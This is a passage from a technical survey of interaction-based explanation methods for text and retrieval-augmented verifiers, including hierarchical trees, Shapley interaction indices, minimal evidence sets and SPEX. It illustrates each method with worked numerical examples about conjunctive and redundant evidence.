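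When the sentences between A and B are relevant, the span's value mixes their effects with those of A and B. If the festival programme is fifth in the list, the span from 2 to 9 still has a value of 0.9, but the programme alone also has a value of 0.9. If the fifth sentence is the old interview that says Valdo was born in Braga, the span's value falls to 0.5. In both cases, A and B alone have a combined value of 0.9, but no score in the tree shows this.

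Reordering the evidence changes which groups the tree can show. If the ten sentences are shuffled at random, A and B have a one-in-five chance of being next to each other. The tree could therefore show the pair in some orders and not in others, even though the verifier might give the same verdict with the same probability in every order. A user could move sentences they suspect are linked next to each other, but they would need to know which sentences to suspect. The move can also change the verifier's score, in which case the tree explains a different decision.

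### Merging groups at any distance

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives two arguments against the connecting rule. First, modern language models are almost all transformers, which calculate the relations between all words in parallel and don't need to combine neighbours first. Second, many tasks require reasoning over separate parts of the input. The first argument shows that a model can link distant words directly, but not that a trained model does so for a particular input, which is what an explanation has to show.

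Their method starts with each word as its own group. At every step it calculates an interaction score for each pair of groups, merges the pair with the highest score, and records the result. A text of n words becomes a single group after n − 1 merges. The interaction score measures how much removing one group changes the attribution of the other:

φ(i, j) = |score(i) − score(i without j)| + |score(j) − score(j without i)|

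The score can come from any attribution method that works on groups, and different methods can produce different trees. The researchers used leave-one-out and LIME. For LIME, removing a group means refitting the linear formula using only the samples that do not contain it.

One of their examples comes from MNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one text follows from another. The first text mentions an available buffet, and the second contains "has a buffet". The method first merges the two mentions of the buffet and later merges "has a" with "available", which the researchers consider the key combination for the verdict. Under the adjacency rule, these words would be merged only when the whole input became one group.

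The example shows single words, but the same procedure works with sentences as units. With leave-one-out, both halves of the formula are equal, and the score becomes

φ(i, j) = 2 × |v(D) − v(D without i) − v(D without j) + v(D without both)|

The table applies this to sentences from the film example and to two invented, independent pieces of evidence that each add 0.4 to v. Any other evidence in the list is irrelevant.

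| Pair | First piece alone | Second piece alone | Merged group | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive: A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Redundant: C and D | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Independent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

Because φ uses absolute values, the method merges redundant sentences as readily as conjunctive ones. The tree still distinguishes the two cases, since the redundant sentences score 0 separately and 0.8 as a group. For the claim about the director's and the composer's birthplaces, φ is 0.8 for A and B and 0 for A and F, so the tree correctly pairs A with B and F with G, which single-piece scores cannot do.

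Leave-one-out can also miss interactions, because it measures each one with all the other evidence present. If the list includes the festival programme, removing A, B or both leaves v at 0.9, so their φ is zero. If three sentences are each sufficient, φ is zero for any pair of them too, because removing both changes nothing.

Without the rule, the search also needs more runs of the verifier. Choosing the first merge takes 56 runs instead of 20 with ten sentences, and 821 instead of 80 with forty pieces. The merges are also harder to draw, because scattered groups do not fit into an ordinary tree diagram. The researchers instead print one row for each merge, showing only the new group and its score.

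### Does dropping the rule improve explanations?

Ju and colleagues tested their method on BERT, a pretrained transformer, with two datasets. SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and MNLI contains pairs of texts. They calculated AOPC, the average fall in the deletion test, for the top 10% and 20% of words, either deleting them or replacing them with padding. The table shows the average over these eight tests, in percentage points, from the 2022 preprint and the version Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published as *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*.

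| Method | 2022 preprint | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| LIME | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| ACD | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| HEDGE | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Unrestricted merging | 62.8 | 63.6 with leave-one-out, 68.5 with LIME |

The lead over HEDGE holds in both versions, but the comparison with LIME changed. In the preprint, unrestricted merging beat LIME by 6.6 points. In the published version, merging based on leave-one-out beats LIME by only 1.1 points, while merging based on LIME itself beats it by 6.0.

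That larger lead involved choosing the best result after testing. Ju and colleagues evaluated each layer of the LIME-based tree separately, because scores from different layers are not comparable, and kept the best one. To compensate, they used the best of ten runs for ordinary LIME. They also acknowledge that AOPC tends to favour methods that score words by removing them. They did not test the explanations on readers.

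The lead over HEDGE cannot be credited entirely to dropping the rule, because the two methods differ in other ways. The version based on leave-one-out beats HEDGE by about 11 points on SST-2 and 7 on MNLI. If the main benefit were linking distant text, one might expect a larger lead on MNLI, where the model has to compare two texts. MNLI scores were higher to begin with, which left less room for improvement, but these results still give no special support to the argument about distance.

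The ablation is better evidence, because it changes only how the groups merge. The researchers tested their method with the adjacency rule restored, so that only neighbouring groups could merge, and with groups merged at random. Unrestricted merging consistently did best on both datasets. Merging only neighbours came second and still beat plain leave-one-out, so many useful combinations were local. Random merging helped slightly on SST-2 and hardly at all on MNLI. The researchers suspect that random groups are more likely to contain a meaningful combination when the text is short.

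The same methods rank differently in other studies. When Chen and colleagues deleted the top 20% of words for BERT on SST-2, LIME scored 13.4 and HEDGE 47.9. In the corresponding test by Ju and colleagues, LIME scored 55.8 and HEDGE 44.1. The two teams trained their own copies of BERT and may have configured LIME differently, but a gap this large shows that a baseline's strength depends heavily on how researchers run it. The ablation avoids most of this problem because its variants share the same code and model.

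These deletion tests also reveal little about whether the groups are right. The HEDGE study ranked only the single words at the bottom of the tree, so a tree with the same words but different branches would have received the same score. To test the groups, the researchers moved the words of the most important span to random places in the sentence and measured how far the prediction fell. On SST-2 with an LSTM, an older type of network, it fell by 0.020 for HEDGE and 0.015 for ACD. This test suits phrases, whose meaning depends on word order, but it would not show whether a verifier had combined two complete sentences.

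### Faster trees and groups across two texts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, present a faster way to build trees without the adjacency rule, called Poincaré Explanation. Their motivating example is the sentence "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness", in which "even" and "sorrow" are an important combination but not neighbours. The method works in three steps:

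1. It trains two projections that place the model's internal representations of words in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that represents tree-like structures well. One projection captures how words relate to the labels, and the other captures grammar.
2. It estimates the contribution of words by leave-one-out.
3. It gives every pair of words a cost and merges the cheapest pairs first, much as an algorithm for a minimum spanning tree adds the shortest links first.

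The cost of a pair is

cost(i, j) = −contribution(i and j) + α₁ × distance in meaning + ½ α₂ × combined depth in the grammar tree

On Yelp reviews, the method took 2.2 seconds on average to build a tree, compared with 16.2 seconds for unrestricted merging based on leave-one-out and 70.3 seconds for HEDGE. It also did much better in word deletion tests on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, with an average AOPC of 0.328. HEDGE scored 0.111, and unrestricted merging scored 0.135 with LIME and 0.090 with leave-one-out. The leave-one-out version scored below HEDGE, whereas Ju and colleagues found the opposite, so removing the adjacency rule does not reliably improve a method's score.

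Despite its speed and scores, the method is unsuitable for joint evidence, because its cost formula favours pairs with a large total contribution and has no term for their interaction. For the earlier claim about the director's and the composer's birthplaces, we can leave out the terms for meaning and grammar and measure a pair's contribution as the fall in v when both pieces are removed. A and B together contribute 0.4, because the composer's half of the claim still has its evidence. A and F contribute 0.8, because removing them leaves both halves unsupported. The method would therefore merge A with F, although the verifier never combined them. The terms for meaning and grammar can also join related words, regardless of how the model used them.

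Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, avoid trees altogether. They point out that when a model compares two sentences, the critical interactions usually link words from different sentences, so methods that merge neighbours are not applicable. Their method, GMASK, learns how likely each word is to belong to each of several groups and how important each group is. In every training trial it assigns the words to groups, keeps one group, masks everything else, and checks whether the model still makes its original prediction. It also favours solutions in which each sentence's words are spread evenly over the groups and only a few groups are important. A word's final score is

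score(word) = Σ [ probability that the word is in the group × importance of the group ]

The model correctly judged one test pair, "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" and "a man playing banjo on the floor", to be contradictory. To explain this judgment, GMASK put "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" in the important groups, while LIME mainly selected words from the first sentence.

Of the five methods tested on BERT, GMASK had the highest AOPC on all four datasets. Its lead was small on one dataset (0.319 against 0.310) and large on another (0.309 against 0.232). With an older model, a method that scores words individually did better than GMASK on two of the four datasets.

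Its training trials suit conjunctive evidence. If the units were sentences, keeping only A or only B would not preserve the verdict on the film claim, so training would favour putting them in the same group. It would not favour grouping C and D, since either is enough alone. But the method again gives each unit a single final score, and the deletion tests use only those scores. The method also prefers even groups, which mixes words from both sentences whether or not the model combined them, so a mixed group is not in itself evidence of an interaction.

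All these experiments on text used words as units, and their inputs were single sentences, questions, reviews or pairs of short texts. The models did not have to combine evidence from several documents, so the case for dropping the adjacency rule in that setting rests mainly on the structural argument. Testing it directly on a small verifier would take little compute. With ten sentences as units, unrestricted merging based on leave-one-out needs fewer than 100 runs for the entire tree, compared with the 500 altered inputs per claim that Bussotti and colleagues used for LIME and SHAP.

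### One branch for each sentence

A tree places each piece of evidence in a single branch, but a sentence may need to be combined separately with several others. Suppose the claim is "The director of *The Glass Harbour* was born in Porto and studied in Lisbon." The evidence is A, B and a new sentence, H, which says that Valdo studied in Lisbon. Each part of the claim adds 0.4 to v when its evidence is complete. The first part needs A and B, and the second needs A and H, but B and H do not depend on each other.

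The interaction scores from the leave-one-out formula reflect this: φ is 0.8 for A and B, 0.8 for A and H, and 0 for B and H. But the tree can merge A directly with only one of B and H. If it merges A with B first, H joins the pair, and a reader cannot tell whether H worked with A, with B, or only with the two together. If it merges A with H first, the same uncertainty applies to B.

A better merging rule cannot fix this, because any two groups in a tree are either separate or one contains the other. The group of A and B and the group of A and H share only sentence A, so they cannot both appear in the same tree. Real datasets such as FEVEROUS contain evidence sets that overlap in this way.

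Longer chains cause a related problem. In the three-hop question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, the fact that Belfast is in Northern Ireland links the other two facts, his place of death and the currency. But if the model needs all three facts, removing any one or two of them has the same effect, so every pair has the same φ. The first merge is then arbitrary, and the tree may join the place of death directly to the currency.

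A graph can at least show overlapping pairs, because one sentence can have links to several others. For the claim about Porto and Lisbon, a graph could link A to both B and H without linking B to H. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) uses a directed graph, in which one word's influence on another can differ from the reverse, and tests it on two sentiment datasets. A graph can be more crowded than a tree, however, since a tree of ten sentences always has nine merges, while a graph can have up to 45 links, or 90 if they are directed.

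## How is an interaction between pieces of evidence measured?

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that smaller groups of pieces do not account for. Measuring it for two pieces takes four runs of the verifier: with both pieces, with each one alone, and with neither. With three or more pieces, researchers must also decide how to divide a joint effect among groups of different sizes, and measures differ in how they do this. The result also depends on the scale of the score and on how researchers remove a piece from the input. Another approach lists the smallest sets of pieces that are enough for a verdict, or whose removal changes it.

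### Two pieces

The formula that HEDGE applies to neighbouring spans also works for any two pieces of evidence:

interaction(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The interaction between two pieces of evidence, A and B, is the effect of adding A when B is present minus the effect of adding A when B is absent. Swapping A and B gives the same number.

For the conjunctive sentences A and B, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8. For the redundant sentences C and D, it is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. If either sentence alone raised v halfway, to 0.5, the interaction would be 0. The interaction distinguishes these three cases, which have identical Shapley values.

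A negative interaction can indicate conflict as well as redundancy. B and E give Valdo different birthplaces, and their interaction when A is present is 0.5 − 0.9 − 0.0 + 0.1 = −0.3. Their separate effects have opposite signs, which distinguishes this conflict from redundancy.

Without A, B and E have no interaction, so the full formula includes the set T of other pieces in the input:

interaction(i, j | T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

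The leave-one-out version of Ju and colleagues' tree method uses only one T, the set of all the other pieces. Most of the measures below combine the results for several sets T.

The sign of an interaction also depends on convention. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues, 2026) measures whether two search methods provide the same information about which passages support an answer. In its formula, a positive number means redundancy and a negative one means synergy.

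### Three pieces that are all necessary

The question about the currency used where Billy Giles died depends on three facts: he died in Belfast (P), Belfast is in Northern Ireland (Q), and Northern Ireland uses the pound (R). Suppose v is 0.9 when all three facts are present and 0.1 otherwise. The interaction between P and Q is then 0 without R and 0.8 with R.

The Möbius coefficient credits a joint effect to the exact group that produces it. It adds and subtracts v over all subsets of the group:

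m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), for every T inside S

For the three facts, this becomes

m(PQR) = v(PQR) − v(PQ) − v(PR) − v(QR) + v(P) + v(Q) + v(R) − v(none)

= 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

Each pair has a coefficient of 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0, and each single fact also has a coefficient of 0. The coefficients describe v completely, because v(S) is v(none) plus the coefficients of all the non-empty groups inside S. They can represent overlapping pairs, which no tree can show. For the claim that the director was born in Porto and studied in Lisbon, the coefficients are 0.4 for the pair A and B, 0.4 for the pair A and H, and 0 for every other group.

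The number of coefficients doubles with each extra piece of evidence, so researchers often report only those for single pieces and pairs. They then have to decide how to handle the triple's 0.8.

The Shapley interaction index, an older measure from game theory, averages the pair's interaction over different sets of other pieces. It treats P and Q as one unit, puts that unit and the remaining pieces in a random order, and calculates the interaction with whatever comes before the unit. R comes first in half of the orders, so the result is

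½ × 0 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.4

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep P and Q separate in the order and calculate the interaction with the pieces that precede both. R precedes both in only one third of the orders:

⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 0.8 ≈ 0.27

This is the order-2 version of their index, which covers groups of up to two pieces. A single piece's score is its effect when no other piece is present, which is 0 for each of the three facts.

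### Axioms behind the numbers

Both indices satisfy versions of three of the four conditions for Shapley values. They differ on the fourth, efficiency, which here requires the scores for single pieces and groups together to add up to the total gain in v.

The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency. The values for the three pairs add up to 1.2, although the evidence raised v by only 0.8. The index instead satisfies a recursive axiom, which requires the interaction of P and Q to equal P's Shapley value when Q is always present minus P's Shapley value when Q is absent. When Q is present, P and R share a gain of 0.8, so P gets 0.4. P gets 0 when Q is absent, so the difference is again 0.4.

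The Shapley-Taylor index keeps efficiency and adds an interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, if an effect appears only when a whole group is present, smaller subgroups get no credit unless they have the maximum size the explanation covers. In the order-2 version, the single facts therefore get a score of zero, and each of the three pairs gets a third of the 0.8.

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the older index exaggerates interactions. When a result needs all n pieces of evidence, the index's pairwise scores add up to n/2 times the gain. With five necessary pieces and a gain of 0.8, the scores for the ten pairs would total 2.0.

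In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) object to the distribution axiom because it makes a single piece's score depend only on what that piece does alone. In one of their examples, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them, and each pair has some chance of failing to cooperate. When that chance is 0.2, the order-2 Shapley-Taylor scores are all zero, even though smaller teams produce a positive result.

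Faith-Shap keeps efficiency and the other three conditions, but replaces the distribution axiom with a requirement that the scores for single pieces and pairs approximate v as closely as possible over all subsets. The approximation uses the same weights that produce Shapley values in a linear fit. For the three facts, let s be the score of each fact and p the score of each pair. Efficiency requires 3s + 3p = 0.8. The scores add up to a gain of s for one fact and 2s + p for two, but both actual gains are 0. For three pieces the weights are equal, so the best fit minimises s² + (2s + p)², which gives s ≈ −0.13 and p = 0.4.

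The total squared error is half that of the Shapley-Taylor scores, but the single scores are easy to misread. A user could take −0.13 to mean that the place of Giles's death counts against the answer, although adding it never lowers v.

The choice of index matters more when the evidence could have another structure. Suppose three news reports make the same statement and a verifier accepts it once any two are present. The table compares this case with the earlier case of three facts, again with a gain of 0.8.

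| Measure | All three necessary | Any two enough |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | single 0, pair 0, triple 0.8 | single 0, pair 0.8, triple −1.6 |
| Shapley interaction index | pair 0.4 | pair 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | single 0, pair 0.27 | single 0, pair 0.27 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | single −0.13, pair 0.4 | single 0.27, pair 0 |

The order-2 Shapley-Taylor scores are the same in both columns, so they do not show whether the third piece was necessary. The older index distinguishes the cases, but its pairwise score of 0 does not show that no single report is enough. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the index for this result in their example of majority voting. When the maximum order is raised to three, the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores both equal the Möbius coefficients, and this difficulty no longer arises.

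For a few pieces of evidence, the Möbius coefficients are therefore the safest choice, as long as readers see all of them, because the sign of a single coefficient can mislead. If any one of three reports were enough, the triple would have a coefficient of +0.8, the same as for three necessary facts. The pairs would show the redundancy, with coefficients of −0.8 instead of 0.

### Probabilities, logarithms and odds

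Suppose v is 0.1 without evidence, 0.3 with either of two passages, and 0.9 with both. On the probability scale, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. On the logarithmic scale, it is

ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 − ln 0.3 + ln 0.1 = 0

An interaction is the difference between the observed result and the result expected if the separate effects simply added up, and that expected result depends on the scale. Each passage triples the probability whether or not the other is present, so the effects add up on the logarithmic scale, where the interaction is zero, but not on the probability scale. The log-odds scale, ln[v / (1 − v)], gives a third value for the interaction.

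| Scale | Probability with both passages if effects add up | Interaction when it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Log-odds | 0.62 | +1.69 |
| Logarithm | 0.90 | 0 |

In the clearest cases, the interaction has the same sign on every scale. A and B have no effect separately, so their interaction is positive on any scale that rises with probability. The interaction between C and D is always negative for a similar reason. The sign can depend on the scale when pieces have some effect alone and a larger effect together, which is probably common in real evidence.

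Published methods measure interactions on several scales. HEDGE and Ju and colleagues' method use probabilities. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier's raw score for a class, before it is converted into a probability, and for written answers it uses the average log-probability per token. Averaging makes the sizes of interactions hard to compare between answers. If two passages jointly determine one word in a twenty-word answer, the average divides their interaction by about twenty.

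Zheng and colleagues also use log-probability, but for the correct answer in the dataset. This shows whether a passage helps to produce the right answer, but it does not explain what the model wrote when it answered wrongly.

*What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) scores each answer as right or wrong. It takes questions that a system answered incorrectly and generates new answers after adding missing evidence, after deleting passages that do not support the answer, and after doing both. It therefore measures the interaction between two repairs to the input. A right-or-wrong score is practical when a model's probabilities are unavailable, but it can exaggerate joint effects. If the two passages above produced the correct answer only when v passed 0.5, the four results would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the interaction would be 1.

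No scale is correct for every purpose. Logarithms suit answers with independent parts, because the probabilities of the parts multiply. Probabilities are easier to read, but they have a ceiling, which can make evidence look redundant when it isn't. For example, if two passages each multiply the odds by nine, either one alone raises v from 0.5 to 0.9, and both together raise it to 0.99. The interaction is 0 in log-odds but −0.31 in probability. Calculating the interaction on two scales requires no extra runs and would show which results depend on the choice of scale.

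### Taking a piece out of the input

Researchers can delete a passage, mask it or replace it with other text. Deletion is the simplest, but it moves the later passages and can change which passage comes first or last.

The order of the passages can by itself change a model's answer. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for explaining answers based on retrieved documents. In one demonstration, the language model Llama 2 was asked to name the best of three tennis players from documents that ranked them by different statistics. It chose Roger Federer when a ranking by match wins came first, and Novak Djokovic when the same document came second. Zheng and colleagues avoid deletion tests partly because of such position effects. Repeating a deletion test with the passages in several orders would show whether an apparent interaction is only an effect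 of position.

Masking replaces the words of a passage with a neutral symbol, which keeps every passage in its place, but a model may react to a long run of these symbols as unusual input. Masking and deletion can give different results even for single sentences. The 2022 tree method of Ju and colleagues beat LIME by 13.8 points when they replaced the top 20% of words in film reviews with padding symbols, but by only 4.0 points when they deleted the words.

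Replacement keeps the input natural, but the new text can add evidence of its own. Suppose a researcher removes C or D by changing Porto to Braga in that sentence. Then v might be 0.5 if one sentence is altered, as with other conflicting evidence, and 0 if both are. The interaction would be 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.1 instead of −0.8, because the test measures the effect of contradicting a sentence instead of removing it.

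A systematic version draws replacements from a dataset, either regardless of what remains in the input (marginal) or so that they fit it (conditional). *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that the Shapley-Taylor index satisfies an axiom about inputs that the model does not use under marginal replacement, but not under conditional replacement. This is because text chosen to fit sentence A, for example, could mention Porto and so bring back the removed fact.

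The run without any evidence also needs care. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) does not query the model when there are no sources, and records "N/A" as its answer. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but scoring "N/A" as 0 would distort an interaction score. If a model had learned the answer in training, v would be about 0.9 with or without evidence, and the true interaction would be 0. Recording 0 for the empty input would change the interaction to −0.9, and two irrelevant passages would look redundant.

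### Gradients or repeated queries

The measures so far need only the model's outputs, including probabilities in some cases. Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, also needs access to the model's internals. It moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text and adds up second derivatives along the way. These derivatives measure how a change in one input alters the effect of another. For text, the method works on the numerical representations of words, so a researcher must add up the results for all the words in two passages to get one score for the pair.

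This avoids running the model on every subset, but the model must be smooth enough to differentiate twice. It also requires access to the model's gradients, so it does not work with a model that users can reach only through a paid interface. The intermediate inputs are not real text, and the model may behave differently on a half-faded sentence than when the sentence is absent.

Archipelago, by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It calculates each pair's interaction twice, once with all the other pieces present and once with all of them absent, and averages the squares of the two values. When the festival programme is in the list, leave-one-out misses the interaction between A and B, but Archipelago detects it. The interaction is 0 with the other pieces present and 0.8 with them absent, so the average square is 0.32.

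Archipelago then merges pairs that share a piece. It correctly joins the three facts about Billy Giles, because every pair interacts when the third fact is present. But it would also merge A, B and H for the claim about Porto and Lisbon, so the result would no longer show that B and H did not depend on each other. Squaring removes the sign too, so the detection step does not separate conjunctive pairs from redundant ones.

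### Listing the sets that decide the output

A sufficient set of evidence produces the output by itself, and a removal set changes the output when it is taken away. Either kind of set is minimal if no smaller part of it has the same effect.

| Evidence | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal removal sets |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both necessary | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| C or D enough | {C}, {D} | {C, D} |
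| A necessary, with B or a list L | {A, B}, {A, L} | {A}, {B, L} |
| P, Q and R all necessary | {P, Q, R} | {P}, {Q}, {R} |
| Any two of three reports | each of the three pairs | each of the three pairs |

The lists for conjunctive and redundant evidence are mirror images, and readers can understand them without mathematics. The lists also distinguish a case where three facts are all necessary from one where any two of three reports are enough. Converting probabilities to logarithms doesn't change the lists, because the same sets of evidence still produce the output, but the method used to remove evidence can change them.

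RAGE searches the retrieved documents for both kinds of set. It either removes documents until the original answer changes, or starts with none and adds documents until the model gives the target answer. It tries small sets first and orders sets of the same size by estimated relevance. In a demonstration about how many times Djokovic won a player-of-the-year award from 2010 to 2019, the tool cited five documents, one for each year he won.

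The search stops at the first set that works, so for redundant evidence it would report C or D but not both. A user could then wrongly conclude that the other document was irrelevant.

A sufficient set can also stop working when other evidence returns. A and B are enough for "supported" by themselves, but adding E lowers v to 0.5 and could change the verdict. In their later work, Rorseth and colleagues address this with two kinds of rule:

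- A retention rule names sources that guarantee a chosen kind of output whenever they are present, whatever else is in the input.
- An omission rule names sources whose absence guarantees a chosen kind of output, again whatever else is in the input.

The algorithm finds all the minimal rules by starting with the full set of sources and working down to smaller sets. If a set doesn't guarantee the output, none of its subsets do either, so the search can skip them. With ten sources, finding both kinds of rule for HotpotQA questions took about 750 model calls on average.

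The researchers tested the rules on 50 HotpotQA questions, each with two necessary sources and three distractors, using GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each question, the expected retention rule was that having both necessary sources guarantees the correct answer. The algorithm found nearly all of these rules, but it also found many that required fewer of the necessary sources. The omission rules it found were almost always expected, but it missed many other expected ones because the models still answered correctly without some necessary sources.

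An unexpected rule may still describe the model accurately. One question was whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first. The Shins formed in 1996, and some distractors gave earlier release dates for Beastie Boys songs, so a model could infer the answer from one of those distractors and the article on The Shins. The dataset did not mark these distractors as evidence, but the rules correctly identified them as alternatives. In other cases, the models seem to have guessed from what they learned in training.

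The main weakness of these lists is that they omit the size of each effect. A fall in v from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the verdict, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 may not. When the model's probabilities are available, printing v beside each set would supply this information without running the model again.

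## Can interactions be found among hundreds of sentences?

Testing every group of sentences becomes impractical long before an input has hundreds of them. SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few groups affect the output, and chooses which sentences to remove so that the changes in v identify those groups. One explanation still takes tens of thousands of runs of the model. A later method, ProxySPEX, takes about a tenth as many. On long inputs, both predict a model's scores better than single-piece scores do, but there is less evidence that the groups they report are the ones the model combined.

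### The cost of listing every group

An input of 128 sentences contains 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples. Indices such as Faith-Shap use a formula with a separate term for every group up to a chosen size. A formula that goes up to triples has 1,350 terms for 20 sentences and 349,632 for 128. Kang and colleagues, who introduced SPEX, note that a standard benchmark for these indices contains no input with more than 20 units. In their tests on HotpotQA, they could include triples for inputs of up to 31 sentences and pairs for up to 63.

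Most of those terms are probably close to zero. If the verdict on the film claim depends only on sentences A and B, adding 126 irrelevant sentences creates hundreds of thousands of terms but no new effects. The difficulty is finding the few terms that matter without calculating all the rest.

### Writing v as a sum over groups

SPEX is short for Spectral Explainer. It uses a Fourier transform, a technique best known for splitting a sound into pure tones. Here it splits v into contributions from groups of sentences:

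v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), over every group T

S is the set of sentences left in the input, and F(T) is the coefficient of group T. The formula adds F(T) if S contains an even number of the sentences in T, and subtracts it if S contains an odd number. These are the coefficients for the conjunctive and redundant pairs from the film example:

| Group | Conjunctive: A and B | Redundant: C and D |
|---|---|---|
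| Empty group | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| First sentence | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Second sentence | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Both sentences | 0.2 | −0.2 |

For example, with only A in the input, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is the correct value of v. The pair's coefficient distinguishes the two cases, because four times the coefficient equals the interaction, which is +0.8 or −0.8. When the input contains other sentences, four times the coefficient equals the average interaction over all subsets of those sentences.

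Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients over Möbius coefficients because a model's scores contain small, irregular variations. Adding and subtracting scores to compute a Möbius coefficient can amplify these variations, but they stay small in the Fourier coefficients. SPEX can then convert the Fourier coefficients into Möbius coefficients, Shapley values or the other indices without running the model again.

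The method assumes that only a few coefficients are far from zero (sparsity) and that those coefficients belong to small groups. The film example satisfies both assumptions, because A and B produce only four non-zero coefficients however many irrelevant sentences surround them. On HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX used 73 coefficients on average. That number doesn't confirm sparsity, because SPEX searches only for a small set of large coefficients. A better test is how well these coefficients predict the model's scores.

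The sparsity assumption fits poorly when evidence is highly redundant. If any one of ten sentences is enough for the verdict, and reaching the verdict raises v by 0.8, the effect is spread over 1,024 coefficients, all of which except the constant are about 0.0008 in size. SPEX would probably miss these small coefficients, and its output would suggest that none of the ten sentences mattered.

### How SPEX identifies the groups

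A mask specifies which sentences to keep and which to remove. SPEX chooses all its masks before it runs the model, so the runs can take place in parallel.

SPEX starts with eight random lists of sentences, each containing about half of the input. Switching a list on flips each of its sentences between kept and removed. The eight lists can be on or off in 256 combinations, which gives 256 masks. SPEX runs the model on each mask and converts the 256 scores into 256 totals. Each possible group of sentences contributes its coefficient to exactly one total. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain just one large coefficient. Such a total shows that a group matters but doesn't identify the group.

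To identify the group, SPEX picks a set of sentences and repeats the 256 runs, masking those sentences wherever they were unmasked before and unmasking them wherever they were masked. This changes the sign of a group's coefficient if the set contains an odd number of the group's sentences. Repeating this with different sets produces a pattern of signs that can reveal the group.

For example, suppose there are seven sentences, numbered in binary from 001 to 111. The first fixed set contains every sentence whose first digit is 1, and the second and third sets do the same for the second and third digits. If sentence 5, or 101, has the only large coefficient in a total, the total changes sign in the first and third rounds but not in the second. Reading a change as 1 and no change as 0 gives 101, the sentence's number.

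But three rounds are not enough to identify groups. The pair of sentences 1 and 4 (001 and 100) produces the same pattern as sentence 5 (101). SPEX therefore chooses its fixed sets with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. With Kang and colleagues' settings, every group of up to five sentences has a different pattern. Smaller coefficients in the same total may also make some signs wrong. The basic decoder still identifies the group if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it tolerates up to two wrong signs for a group of three.

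Two large coefficients can also fall into the same total. To separate them, SPEX runs the procedure with three different collections of random lists. Groups that share a total in one collection usually have separate totals in another. When SPEX identifies a group, it subtracts that group's contribution from all the totals that contain it, which may leave another group alone in one of them. It repeats this until it can identify no more groups.

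The result is a surrogate model, a short formula that predicts v for any subset of the sentences.

Kang and colleagues give the approximate number of runs as

3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂(n)

For 128 sentences, this comes to 26,880 runs. The appendix gives the actual number as 31,488, because the code requires 40 fixed sets at this length instead of 35, and SPEX needs one more round without a fixed set. That is 63 times the 500 altered inputs that Bussotti and colleagues used for each claim. The number of runs rises slowly with length, to about 43,000 for a thousand units.

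SPEX makes little sense for short inputs. Ten sentences have only 1,024 subsets, so a researcher can run the model on all of them and calculate every interaction exactly. With these settings, running every subset takes less computation than SPEX for inputs of up to 14 sentences. For somewhat longer inputs, Kang and colleagues suggest fitting Fourier coefficients directly for all small groups of sentences.

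### How well does it predict the model's scores?

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 100 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They treated each sentence as a unit and replaced each removed sentence with a symbol for unknown text.

They measured faithfulness by how well each method's formula predicted v for 10,000 random masks per question:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between v and its mean)

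A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the formula does no better than predicting the average score every time. The table compares SPEX with LIME and with Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap that gives every subset equal weight. A dash means the researchers could not feasibly run the method.

| Sentences | LIME, single sentences | Faith-Banzhaf, up to pairs | Faith-Banzhaf, up to triples | SPEX |
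|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.59 | – | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 |

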